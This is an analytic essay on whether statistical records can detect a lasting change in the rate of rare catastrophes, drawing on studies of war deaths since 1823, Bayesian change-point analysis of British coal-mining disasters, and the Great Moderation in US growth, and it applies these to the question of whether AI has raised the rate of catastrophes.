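Researchers have looked harder for a break in the record of wars than in that of any other rare, deadly event. Public datasets list wars and their battle deaths since the early 19th century, and the main question is whether large wars became rarer or less deadly after the Second World War. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since the war the "long peace" because the superpowers had avoided fighting each other, though other wars continued. The psychologist Steven Pinker later argued that the long peace was part of a broad decline in violence.

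Most of these wars are far too small to count as catastrophes under the 1% definition. Based on figures in *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018), even the two world wars killed about 0.5% and 0.8% of the world's population in battle. Both wars pass 1% only when civilian deaths are included.

### Heavy-tailed war sizes

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, proposed in the 1940s that wars break out at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law:

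P(battle deaths > x) is proportional to x^−(α − 1).

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The data come from Correlates of War, the dataset most researchers in this dispute use. The gaps between wars were consistent with a Poisson process. A power law with α = 1.53 fit the 51 wars above 7,061 deaths, which means wars with ten times as many deaths are only about 3.4 times as rare.

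Clauset illustrates this with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people before a single giant sharply raised the average.

When α is below 2, the theoretical average number of deaths per war is infinite, so the average across recorded wars never converges, however long the record. This rules out the obvious test of comparing average deaths per war before and after 1945.

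### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset instead counted large wars, defined as the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To find out how often chance alone would produce such a calm, Clauset simulated histories that kept the starting years of all 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. The underlying distribution of war sizes was therefore constant throughout each history, yet 62% of the histories contained a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a burst of violence like that of 1914–1939.

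The 62% is the chance of finding such a calm somewhere in 181 years. If large wars arrived at a constant rate of 24 in 181 years, a 64-year period chosen in advance would have five or fewer only about 15% of the time. The lower figure is fairer if there was good reason to single out 1945 in advance, but both are well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars keep occurring once every 12.8 years, the calm will become statistically significant about 100 years after 2003. Even if there were no large wars at all, that date would come only a few decades sooner. Spagat and van Weezel, citing Clauset's earlier paper, give the time needed for significance as 100 to 140 years if large wars continue at the same rate.

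Clauset concludes that the process that produces wars may have changed but cannot have changed dramatically. Whether this is right depends on what counts as dramatic, because even a test for a change at a date chosen in advance would miss a halving of the pre-1940 rate about 60% of the time.

The data are even less informative about the very largest wars. If nothing has changed, Clauset's model implies a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the rival hypothesis that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945 fits the data equally well, because no later war has come close to that size.

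### Cirillo and Taleb's objection

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from 2,000 years of wars. They argue that the recorded average understates the danger because the record probably omits the worst wars that could occur.

No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll must be finite. Their method stretches the scale of deaths so that this upper limit moves to infinity, fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest wars, and converts the result back to deaths. The estimated true average is considerably higher than the recorded one. They also find no trend in the gaps between the largest wars. The review by Petropoulos and colleagues restates their view that, with gaps this long, a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

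Spagat and van Weezel object that Cirillo and Taleb have refused to let other researchers examine their data. They also argue that a model can fit 565 wars well even if the process changed near the end. They compare this to a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time for the last 65. A test of the overall share of heads would detect a problem about 20% of the time, while a test of the last 65 flips alone would detect it about 90% of the time. Cirillo and Taleb did not run the equivalent test for wars after 1945.

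### Searches for the date of a change

Other statisticians have estimated the date of the break from the data. Nils Lid Hjort did this in a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, using the same 51 wars to which Clauset fitted his power law. He found that the most likely break was in February 1965, at the start of the second phase of the Vietnam War. He estimated α at 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. If those values were exact, the share of these wars that reach a million battle deaths would have fallen from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 100.

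Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, but that figure does not account for the search over dates. A general test of stationarity did not reject it, and a version tuned to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06.

The year 1965 still appears in accounts of this research, such as PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. The finished paper gives a different date. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modeled all 95 wars instead of only the largest and found that the most likely change was in 1950. Hjort gives a formula for the full distribution in a University of Oslo talk. With r = (z − 1000) / μ and one symbol renamed, it is

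P(battle deaths ≤ z) = [r^θ / (1 + r^θ)]^c.

For large wars, the chance of exceeding z falls in proportion to z^−θ, so θ corresponds to α − 1 in Clauset's model, while c and μ shape the rest of the distribution. Using all the wars gives the test more data, but it also lets a change among smaller wars affect the result. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess for the date of the break, but that the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

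Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several breaks. They first tested standard methods on artificial power-law data, and most failed badly. When the artificial data contained no break, one of the two methods they kept still detected at least one about 45% of the time, and the other detected three or more over 60% of the time. They are therefore highly confident only in dates on which both methods agree.

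An analysis of the Correlates of War data, with civil and colonial wars included, found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Results for raw deaths in a second dataset were less clear, with candidate breaks in the 1910s, 1930s, 1940s and 1990s. The analysis found no break among wars fought entirely between non-state groups.

Two breaks around the world wars suggest that the years from 1914 to 1945 may have been an exceptionally violent interruption, after which war returned to something like its 19th-century pattern. This differs from a single turn toward peace, but someone who compares the postwar decades only with the decades just before them will see a large improvement in either case.

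### Absolute deaths or deaths per person

Spagat and van Weezel changed the unit to battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, and they counted civil wars too. Their preferred dataset has 362 wars up to 1945 and 212 afterwards. Two of the earlier wars killed at least 499 people per 100,000. If every later war had the same 2-in-362 chance of doing so, the probability that none would is

(1 − 2/362)^212 = 0.31.

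They repeated this calculation for every size of war. No test rejected the no-change hypothesis at the 5% level with a break at 1945, but many did with a break at 1950, some at the 1% level. The choice of year matters because two of the deadliest wars, the last phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, began between the two dates. The tests reuse the same wars, so the many rejections are weaker evidence than the same number from independent tests would be.

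Spagat and van Weezel say that adjusting for population is essential to their result. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) shows how much the adjustment matters. For each possible break year from 1859 to 1970, it estimates the probability that the share of wars above a given size fell after that year, then averages over sizes. The average never exceeded 37% when size was measured in raw deaths, but when it was measured in deaths per person, the average was above 66% for every break year from 1940 onward and highest for 1947.

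Clauset argues against dividing war deaths by world population because doing so assumes that every person adds equally to the violence of every war. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much that the division almost always creates an apparent decline, even if wars have not changed. A war with the same number of deaths would look almost five times smaller in 2000 than in 1850. Fagan and colleagues also found in simulations that a sudden change in population could hide a real break in deaths or make one appear elsewhere.

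Those who use deaths per person reply that it measures something people care about, the risk that a randomly chosen person will die in a war. *After the Hemoclysm*, a later working paper by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, draws a comparison with murder. India had more than 12 times as many murders as El Salvador in 2018 but less than one-sixteenth the murder rate, and both facts are useful for different purposes.

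The two sides can both be right. In Clauset's model, the chance that a new war kills more than a given number of people has stayed the same. But world population has more than tripled since 1950, so killing 1% of humanity now takes more than three times as many deaths. If the model's power law (α = 1.53) holds for wars larger than any on record, the chance that a new war's battle deaths reach 1% of world population has fallen by almost half. Deaths per person are the right unit for estimating the rate of catastrophes on the 1% definition, but a decline that comes entirely from population growth is not evidence that governments have become less warlike.

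### Which wars count

Clauset leaves out civil wars because they have different causes and tend to be smaller. But the Correlates of War list of wars between states has a serious gap. For the years before 1920, it in practice counts a country as a state only if Britain and France recognized it. As a result, Spagat and colleagues note, the list contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913.

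A newer dataset, Project Mars, covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, whether or not the two sides were recognized states. Wars began half as often in the 19th century as after 1950 according to the old list, but almost twice as often according to Project Mars. With the better records, wars therefore appear to have become less frequent rather than more frequent.

| Wars counted | Expected in 1951–2011 at the pre-1951 rate | Actual | Probability of so few without a change |
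|---|---|---|---|
| All conventional wars | 82 | 49 | Below 0.01% |
| Those with more than 4,178 battle deaths | About 40 | 28 | Just over 3% |

This is very strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, though part of that evidence comes from the violent 19th century. Compared with 1900–1950 alone, the probability for all wars is 7%. For the deadliest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a change in raw deaths, and they calculate that their test would probably miss one. Their finding is therefore strongest for the smaller wars, which are least informative about catastrophes.

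Battle deaths are also a poor measure of how deadly a war was. Historians think that tens of millions died in the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 battle deaths. Tanisha Fazal argues that military medicine now saves many wounded soldiers who would once have died, so battle deaths can fall even if fighting does not. Spagat and colleagues accept this but regard it as one reason for the decline, not an objection to it.

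### Wars since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has not changed any of these conclusions. In March 2023, Spagat and colleagues judged that the war was almost certainly already among the deadliest quarter of wars since 1800, but that one war could not reverse their findings. Slides from a later University of Oslo talk by Hjort extend the list of wars between states to 97, through 2023. They still show a significant fall in the 75th percentile of war size (p = 0.022), though that calculation may predate the addition of the last two wars. The change in median war size is not significant.

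Wars since 2004 could hardly have settled whether large wars, as Clauset defines them, became rarer after 1945. The long-peace rate since 1945 implies about 1.8 large wars from 2004 to 2026, while the average rate since 1823 implies about 3. Any number from one to four would be unsurprising at either rate.

### What the data leave open

Conventional wars of all sizes have probably become less frequent, and the average person's risk of dying in battle has probably fallen, but nobody has shown whether wars on the scale of the world wars have become less likely. Spagat and van Weezel, who favor the view that war has declined, say that their findings don't refute Clauset's, and they doubt that any new statistical method will settle the question for good.

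Spagat and colleagues look beyond lists of wars for evidence that large wars became rarer after 1950. They argue that the superpowers learned from the Korean War to keep their wars limited and became warier of trying to overturn the status quo by force. The political scientist Robert Jervis had identified Korea as a turning point in 1980, long before researchers began searching for one statistically. But Jervis was explaining why the Cold War became more intense, with higher military budgets, large armies in Europe and commitments to fight communism around the world. If wars had become more frequent after 1950, historians could have cited the same changes as the cause.

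Clauset's side also can't fully explain its finding. The number of states, the world's population and weapons have all changed enormously since 1823, yet the pattern of war appears to have stayed stable, which Clauset calls a mystery. Europe may have become more peaceful while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became less so, and the two changes may have cancelled out. If so, the steady total was a coincidence, and there is little reason to expect it to survive another large change such as the arrival of advanced AI.

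## Bayesian change-point inference and the prior probability of a break

Researchers who test for a break in the record of wars calculate how often chance alone would produce a calm like the one since 1945. That is different from the probability that a break has occurred, which requires choosing a prior and updating it with the data. People with very different priors soon agree if there are many events, but they can go on disagreeing if there are hardly any.

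### British coal-mining disasters

The standard example is the record of explosions that killed ten or more men in British coal mines between March 1851 and March 1962. *Gibbs sampler* (Lopes, 2014) gives the yearly counts, which total 191. The question is whether the rate changed and, if so, when.

The analyst starts with a prior for the date of the break. The usual choice is uniform, so each year is equally likely to be the last one at the old rate. The analyst then works out how probable the observed counts would be for each possible date. This is the likelihood of that date, and it depends on the two unknown rates, so the analyst averages over them using a prior for each rate. If that prior is an exponential distribution with an average of one disaster a year, the likelihood of a break after year m is proportional to

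L(m) = s! × (N − s)! / [(m + 1)^(s + 1) × (n − m + 1)^(N − s + 1)],

where n is the number of years, N the total number of disasters and s the number up to the end of year m. Finally, the analyst multiplies each likelihood by its prior and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

posterior(m) = prior(m) × L(m) / sum of prior × L over all dates.

With a uniform prior, about a quarter of the posterior probability falls on 1891 as the last year at the old rate, 18% on 1890 and 14% on 1889. No other year gets more than 10%. The analyst estimates the rates by calculating them for every possible date and weighting each result by that date's probability. Lopes gets 3.12 disasters a year before the break and 0.92 after it, with a 95% chance that the break came between 1886 and 1895. Uncertainty about the date hardly affects the rates. If the old rate ended in 1886, the averages before and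 after are 3.3 and 1.0, and if it ended in 1891, they are 3.1 and 0.9.

Green (1995), in *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination*, summarizes earlier analyses of the same disasters. In 1986, Adrian Raftery and Volkan Akman used exact dates and found that the most probable date for the break was 10 March 1890. Carlin, Gelfand and Smith (1992), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems*, found that the most probable year was 1891.

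Raftery and Akman also found that the data were over 10^13 times as probable with a break as without one. Someone who had given a break a prior probability of one in a billion would have ended up about 99.99% sure that one had occurred.

### Updating as the data arrive

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a Bayesian alternative to CUSUM for monitoring data as they come in. It keeps track of the "run length", the time since the last break, and holds a probability for every possible value. When a new observation arrives, each run length predicts it using only the data since that run began. The run lengths then change according to

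P(run grows from r to r + 1) ∝ P(run was r) × P(new observation given that run) × (1 − H)

P(new run begins) ∝ sum over all r of P(run was r) × P(new observation given that run) × H.

The analyst has to supply H, the probability of a break in each period. Adams and MacKay set it to 1/λ, where λ is the average time between breaks. For the coal data they chose a λ of 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, which implies almost six breaks in the record. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive.

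When H is constant, the probability that a new run is beginning is exactly H, whatever the latest observation. Evidence for a break builds only afterwards, as predictions based on short runs fit new data better than those based on long runs.

A simplified version shows how much H matters. Suppose an observer in the 1880s knows that the rate has been 3.1 disasters a year and that the only possible break is a permanent fall to 0.9. A year without a disaster multiplies the odds that the fall has happened by 9.0, a year with one disaster by 2.6, a year with two by 0.76 and a year with three by 0.22. The table gives the probability that the fall has happened for an observer who expects a break every 20 years and for one who expects a break every 200.

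| End of year | Disasters that year | Break expected every 20 years | Break expected every 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1891 | 2 | 11% | 1% |
| 1893 | 1 | 59% | 11% |
| 1895 | 1 | 92% | 47% |
| 1896 | 3 | 73% | 17% |
| 1897 | 0 | 96% | 65% |
| 1898 | 0 | Almost 100% | 94% |

The two observers' prior estimates of how often breaks happen differ tenfold, and in 1895 the observers still disagree badly. By 1898 the difference in priors matters little, because coal mining had enough disasters, and a large enough fall in the disaster rate, to bring the observers close to agreement within seven years.

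### Four years without a catastrophe

Catastrophes are much rarer than mining disasters. Suppose the rate was 0.02 a year, the historical estimate, until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Either it is still 0.02, or AI raised it tenfold to 0.2 at that point. No catastrophe has happened in the four years since, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of that under each hypothesis:

no break: exp(−0.02 × 4) = 0.92

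break: exp(−0.2 × 4) = 0.45.

The quiet years are therefore about twice as probable under "no break" as under a break (0.92 / 0.45). The next table applies that ratio to four priors. The predicted rate is the average of 0.02 and 0.2, weighted by the probability of each.

| Prior probability of a break | Posterior after four quiet years | Predicted rate before | Predicted rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
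| 1% | 0.5% | 0.022 per year | 0.021 per year |
| 10% | 5% | 0.038 per year | 0.029 per year |
| 50% | 33% | 0.110 per year | 0.079 per year |
| 90% | 81% | 0.182 per year | 0.167 per year |

The highest predicted rate is eight times the lowest, both before and after updating on the data. The person who started at 10% should put the probability of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years at 22%, and the person who started at 50% should put it at 41%. Both have used the record correctly, and almost all of their disagreement comes from the prior.

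More quiet years would lower the probability of a break only slowly. Someone who started at 50% would need more than 16 quiet years in total to get below 5%. A single catastrophe during the four years would have had a much larger effect, raising the probability from 10% to 35% or from 50% to 83%. If the rate really is 0.2 per year, someone who starts at 10% will need about 16 years on average to become 90% sure of it, and about three catastrophes will have happened by then.

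The factor of 2 also overstates the evidence against a break, because it assumes that the date of the break is known. If the break was equally likely to come at any time in the four years, some of the quiet years belong to the old regime, and the factor drops to 1.4. If it is equally likely to come at any time in the 20 years from late 2022, most of the possible dates are still ahead, and the quiet years are no evidence against a break in, for example, the 2030s. The factor is then only 1.06, so a prior of 50% falls to 49%.

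### Priors that look neutral

A prior that favors nothing is hard to choose. The example above fixed the new rate at 0.2 a year. Someone unsure of the new rate might instead give it an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. Four quiet years would then lower a 50% chance of a break to 38% and give a predicted rate of 0.054. Someone who wanted to be even more open-minded might use a mean of 10. Four quiet years are then 38 times as likely without a break as with one, so the 50% falls to less than 3%, and the predicted rate is 0.026. The vaguer prior leads to the lower estimate of risk because it puts most of its weight on enormous rates that four quiet years easily rule out.

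In the extreme case Green describes, a completely flat prior for the rates would give all of the posterior probability to the model with the fewest breaks, so the "uninformative" prior Green uses cannot be completely flat.

Priors for the date of a break can mislead too. *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) examines a popular model by the econometrician Siddhartha Chib, in which each year carries some chance that the current regime will end. The model also requires a fixed number of breaks within the record. If exactly one has to occur in the 112 years of coal data, the prior puts all the probability of a later break on the last possible date. With the settings Chib used, the prior gave a 76% chance of a break just before the final year, 1962.

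The prior did no harm in the model with one break, since the evidence for a fall around 1890 was overwhelming. It did affect the model with two breaks, because the data hardly help to decide whether there was a second one. Koop and Potter's figures favor one break over two by a factor of less than 2, compared with about six trillion for one break over none. The prior could therefore determine the date of the second break, and the posterior had a huge spike at the end of the record.

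Drawing the first date uniformly from the whole record and the second uniformly from the years after it seems an obvious repair, but it has a similar fault. It makes the second break almost eight times as likely to come at the last possible date as in the middle of the record. Some skew toward late dates is unavoidable, because the second of two breaks tends to come late, but the ratio would be only 2 if every pair of dates were equally likely.

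The forecast chance of two or more disasters in the next year was more than one-third with Chib's prior and about one-fifth with Koop and Potter's uniform priors. If a break came just before 1962, the estimate of the current rate is based on one year of data and the prior for rates. In the two-break model, that prior had an average of three disasters a year, more than three times the average of about 0.9 a year since 1891.

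Koop and Potter recommend letting some breaks fall after the end of the record. A date beyond 1962 means that the break hasn't happened yet, so prior probability doesn't have to accumulate in the last year. This is especially important for AI, where the suspected break is either very recent or still to come. A prior that forces a break into the record would itself create alarm about the last few years, while one that excludes future breaks would rule out much of what people are worried about.

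### Where a prior could come from

The most obvious source for the prior probability of a break is the frequency of past breaks. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, used it to forecast the interest rate on US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, which divide the period into seven regimes. Their model treats these regimes as draws from a common distribution, so it can use them to estimate how long a new regime might last and what it might look like. The forecast averages over the possibilities that no new break occurs, that one occurs next month, and so on.

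They forecast the 60 months after the end of 1997 with a root mean square error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for standard methods that ignored future breaks. This is encouraging, but it is a test from a single starting date. Interest rates also fell sharply after 2000, in what looks like another break, and a method that allows for breaks ought to do well when one happens.

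Even six breaks leave their frequency uncertain. Six in 606 months is about 1% a month, but the model's estimate for a new regime was about 2.8%. The difference is partly because the model averages over regimes, so a regime that lasted three years counts as much as one that lasted ten.

The record of catastrophes has no comparable series of breaks. A lasting tenfold rise in their rate would have been obvious, and there has been none since 1500, so the rule of three puts the frequency of such breaks below 0.57% a year, or 2.3% for any four-year period. The neutral starting point that Pesaran and colleagues used for their break probabilities would give about 0.4% for four years. The historical frequency therefore cannot yield a four-year prior of 10%, which implies a tenfold break every 38 years on average, or of 50%, which implies one every six years.

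Someone with a high prior can reply that the years since 2022 are not typical, and that perhaps analysts should count transformative technologies instead of years. If industrialization and nuclear weapons are the only two precedents, and neither permanently raised the rate tenfold, the same neutral starting point gives a 17% chance (0.5 / 3) that the next one will. With 100 past technologies on the list, the chance falls to 0.5%. Because neither list contains a break, the prior depends almost entirely on how many cases the analyst counts, which is the reference class problem again.

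Knowledge of mechanisms can narrow the choice of break date. In the coal record, a change in the law is an obvious candidate for the cause of the fall. According to Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* (2022), mine owners could store explosives underground until the Coal Mines Regulations Act took effect on 1 January 1888. If the law worked at once, 1887 was the last year at the old rate. A uniform prior gives 1887 a posterior of 9%. If an analyst instead puts half of the prior on 1887 because of the law and spreads the rest evenly, the posterior for 1887 rises to 92%. The 191 disasters establish that the rate fell, but the conclusion about whether it fell when the law changed depends on the prior.

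A mechanism deserves this much weight only if the analyst had good reason to expect its effect before seeing the counts. Otherwise, giving it that weight repeats the mistake of choosing 1974 after looking at a chart of economic growth. The analyst also has to allow for delay. Owners may have taken years to comply, which would fit a break around 1890 quite well.

Pesaran and colleagues suggest a more systematic approach, in which the probability of a break varies with measurable causes, such as the likelihood of an oil price shock. For AI, the probability would depend on what AI systems can do and how people use them. Arguments about how AI works could in principle justify a prior of 50%, or one well below 1%, but the prior would have to rest on those arguments, because the years without a catastrophe can't justify it.

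Experts can also supply a prior directly. *Prior knowledge elicitation the past present and future* (Aki, 2021) is a long review of methods for turning experts' knowledge into priors. It warns that analysts who don't choose their own priors leave the choice to somebody else, as anyone who used Chib's settings without checking them did.

It is unclear which expert's prior about AI to use, because the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found almost no relation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Updating an expert's current estimate can also count the same evidence twice. An expert who gives a 20% chance of a break today already knows that the last four years were quiet, so halving the odds again for those years would be wrong. The tournament's forecasts avoid this problem because participants made them before ChatGPT came out.

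### When the frequency of breaks may change

A prior based on past breaks assumes that the frequency of breaks is constant, just as extrapolating from historical catastrophes assumes that their rate is constant. AI could violate this assumption too. For example, if AI speeds up the invention of other technologies, breaks might become more common even if AI itself never harms anyone.

Statisticians deal with uncertainty about the probability of a break by adding layers of priors. Pesaran and colleagues give that probability a distribution and put priors on the distribution's parameters. Koop and Potter, in *Forecasting and estimating multiple change-point models*, do something similar for the length of regimes, in a model that can approximate anything from a few breaks to a break in every period. The analyst still has to choose the numbers that define the top layer.

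Those last numbers matter less when there are more breaks to learn from. Pesaran and colleagues had six breaks in 50 years of monthly data, and their results barely changed when they tried different settings for their upper layers, except when a setting forced the regimes to resemble one another too closely.

For catastrophes, the upper layer can easily dominate. Suppose tenfold breaks ordinarily have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, which makes 0.4% over four years. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has raised this to 5% a year. The probability of a break in four years becomes

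0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 18.5% = 2.2%.

The second term, which depends on a guess about whether the frequency of breaks has changed, contributes more than four-fifths of the total. Justifying the 10% would require yet another prior. Adding layers of priors makes the assumptions easier to see, but it can't replace a reason for thinking that AI makes catastrophes more likely.

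## The Great Moderation and the 2008 financial crisis

Statisticians have far more data on economic growth than on catastrophes, because governments publish a new figure every quarter. Economists used these data to identify a large and lasting break in the 1980s, when US growth became much steadier. Some concluded that severe recessions had become unlikely. The financial crisis of 2008 then led to the worst recession since the Second World War.

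### The fall in volatility

Chang-Jin Kim and Charles Nelson in 1999, and Margaret McConnell and Gabriel Perez-Quiros in 2000, independently dated the fall in the volatility of US GDP growth, now called the Great Moderation, to the first quarter of 1984. In *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2002), Stock and Watson put the standard deviation of annual growth at 2.7 percentage points for 1960–1983 and 1.6 for 1984–2001. About 40% of the 168 economic series they examined, from housing starts to employment, had a significant break in variability between 1983 and 1985.

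Blanchard and Simon (2001), in *The Long and Large Decline in U.S. Output Volatility*, argued that volatility had been falling since the 1950s, with an interruption in the turbulent 1970s. Extrapolating such a trend suggests that the economy will keep getting calmer, while a break suggests at most that it will stay as calm as it is. When Stock and Watson included both a trend and a break in one model, only the break was significant, at the 1% level.

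### Policy, business practice or luck

The three main possible explanations for the moderation are that central banks became better at controlling inflation, that businesses changed how they operate, and that the economy had fewer and smaller shocks.

McConnell and Perez-Quiros favored changes in business practice as the explanation, particularly computerized inventory management, which lets manufacturers adjust production more smoothly. Stock and Watson found that this fits the quarterly data, in which the standard deviation of production growth among makers of durable goods fell by 53%, but that of sales growth by only 21%. Over four quarters, however, the two fell by about the same proportion, so better inventory management might explain why quarterly growth became steadier, but not why annual growth did. The shift from manufacturing to services doesn't explain much either, because growth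 would have steadied almost as much if each sector had kept its 1965 share of the economy.

To separate the size of the shocks from the economy's response to them, Stock and Watson fitted one model to the years before 1984 and another to the years after, and then swapped the shocks. The standard deviation of growth would have been 2.63 points in the later economy with the earlier shocks, about as high as before the break, and only 1.48 in the earlier economy with the later shocks. Using a different model, they estimated that the Federal Reserve's tougher response to inflation explained 20 to 30% of the fall in variance. They attributed another 20 to 30% to milder shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40 to 60% to "unknown forms of good luck". Calling that remainder luck is a guess, because it means only that growth became easier to predict for reasons they couldn't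 identify.

Bernanke (2004) argued in *The Great Moderation*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, that such methods give policy too little credit. Economists usually measure a shock as whatever movement their model fails to explain. If firms expect inflation to stay low, they pass on less of a rise in oil prices to their customers, so the same rise looks like a smaller shock. Stock and Watson's figures are consistent with this, since they show that oil prices varied more after 1984 than before.

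### What economists concluded

Bernanke observed that recessions had become "less frequent and less severe", with two mild ones since 1984 compared with four in the previous 15 years. He warned that if the cause was luck, there was no particular reason to expect the calm to last, and he called the debate "very much open". He was still optimistic, because he was confident that policymakers would not forget the lessons of the 1970s. Those lessons were mainly about inflation, but the next crisis began in housing and banking. Stock and Watson were more cautious, writing that the calm "could well be a hiatus before a return to more turbulent economic times".

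The most notorious statement came from Lucas's presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003, *Macroeconomic Priorities*, which declared that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes". Lucas added that it had been solved "for many decades", so he was relying on the whole postwar record, although people often quote the claim as a product of the Great Moderation. Taken literally, the claim still held after 2008, because US output fell by about 4% in that recession, compared with more than a quarter in the Great Depression.

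Lucas's main argument was that making the economy even steadier would bring little benefit. He estimated what people would pay to remove all fluctuations in consumption:

gain = ½ × risk aversion × variance of consumption around its trend.

Lucas's estimate of the gain from further stabilization is 0.05% of consumption, assuming a risk aversion of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.2%. But the 3.2% comes from 1947–2001, a period without a depression. If there were a 2% chance each year of a depression that cut that year's consumption by 25%, preventing those depressions would be worth about 0.6% of consumption at the same risk aversion, more than ten times Lucas's figure. His estimate is a good guide to the gains from further stabilization only if depressions are no longer a realistic danger.

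Arthur Burns, an earlier president of the association, had drawn a similar conclusion in 1959. According to Equitable Growth's *The Great Depression and the Great Recession in the North Atlantic*, he pointed out that more than 25 years had passed without a financial panic or a deep depression. The panic of 2008 came almost half a century later, so most economists of Burns's generation never saw the inference fail.

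Blanchard and Simon wrote that "a major reversal appears unlikely" and that recessions would be much less likely as a result. To support this, they fitted a simple model of quarterly growth to two periods and simulated 100,000 quarters from each version, with normally distributed shocks. A recession began when output fell for two consecutive quarters. They did not calculate the last row of the table, but it follows from their estimates.

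| | 1947–1981 | 1982–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average quarterly growth | 0.87% | 0.85% |
| Standard deviation of shocks | 1.12 points | 0.56 points |
| Average length of simulated expansions | 17 quarters | 51 quarters |
| Average time between quarters in which output falls by 2% or more | 34 years | About 60,000 years |

US output fell by slightly more than 2% in the last quarter of 2008. A fall that large should almost never happen under the later version of the model, but should happen about three times a century under the earlier version.

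The forecast of longer expansions was much more accurate. The US had four recessions in the 15 years before 1984 but only four between 1984 and 2020, and the expansion that began in 2009 was the longest on record. Economists who expected recessions to become less frequent were right, but they were wrong to expect the remaining ones to be mild.

### Whether 2008 ended the moderation

Many economists concluded that the crisis had ended the moderation. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* says the crisis and the recession broke the calm, but leaves open whether the disruption was temporary or lasting.

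Gadea-Rivas, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós (2014), in *The Two Greatest. Great Recession vs. Great Moderation*, tested whether the Great Recession ended the Great Moderation, using data from 1953 to 2013. The standard deviation of quarterly growth was 1.12 percentage points before the 1984 break, 0.50 from then until 2007, and 0.80 from 2008 to 2013. Using several tests, including the Bai-Perron procedure for multiple breaks, they found the fall in volatility in 1984 but no second break around 2008.

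Such tests are weak at detecting breaks near the end of a record, so the researchers also moved the data for 2008–2013 to different points in the calm period. In 93% of cases, the tests still found only the 1984 break. The researchers then extended the record by 15 years with quarters drawn from 2008–2013, as if the pattern of those years had continued, and the Bai-Perron procedure never found a second break.

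Gadea-Rivas and colleagues see this as evidence that the moderation is durable. But in the extended record, growth is about 60% more variable for two decades than it was from 1984 to 2007, and the procedure still does not detect the change. It tests for shifts in the average size of quarterly surprises, which a few terrible quarters barely affect. The result strongly suggests that ordinary quarters remained calm, but it is poor evidence about the risk of crises.

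*The decline in volatility in the US economy. A historical perspective* (Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós, 2018) uses a longer record, with quarterly data from 1875 to 2014. It finds breaks in volatility around 1946 and 1984, and a less certain one in 1917, but none at the Great Depression or the 2008 recession. The absence of a break in 2008 is not very reassuring, because the test did not register the worst depression in American history either.

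The same research found that the main change in the business cycle was in expansions, especially their first year. When the economists replaced the recessions after 1984 with ones from 1946–1984, the 1984 break remained in every simulation, so milder recessions did not cause it. Before 1984, output grew by an average of 1.63% a quarter in the first year of a recovery, but between 1984 and 2007 it grew by only 0.61%. Growth became steadier partly because the economy no longer rebounded quickly from recessions, which does not make an economy safer.

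Both datasets end before the pandemic, when US output fell by about 8% in one quarter of 2020 and rose by almost as much in the next. Two such quarters can dominate a measure of volatility. If 38 of the 40 quarters in a decade have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other two are a fall and a rise of 8 points, the standard deviation for the whole decade is about 1.9 points, well above the level before 1984, even though 95% of the quarters are as calm as during the moderation. Whether the moderation survived 2020 therefore depends on whether "volatility" refers to typical quarters or to all of them.

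### Ordinary variability and the risk of a crisis

Blanchard and Simon had considered whether the calm was simply an absence of large shocks. They excluded recessions from the data and found that the variability of the remaining quarters had still fallen by about two-thirds since the early 1950s. They also found no evidence that large shocks had become less likely, which should have been a warning that the risk of a crisis might not have changed. But they found no evidence that large shocks were a separate process either, so they modeled recessions as runs of ordinary bad quarters. Such runs become rarer when ordinary shocks shrink.

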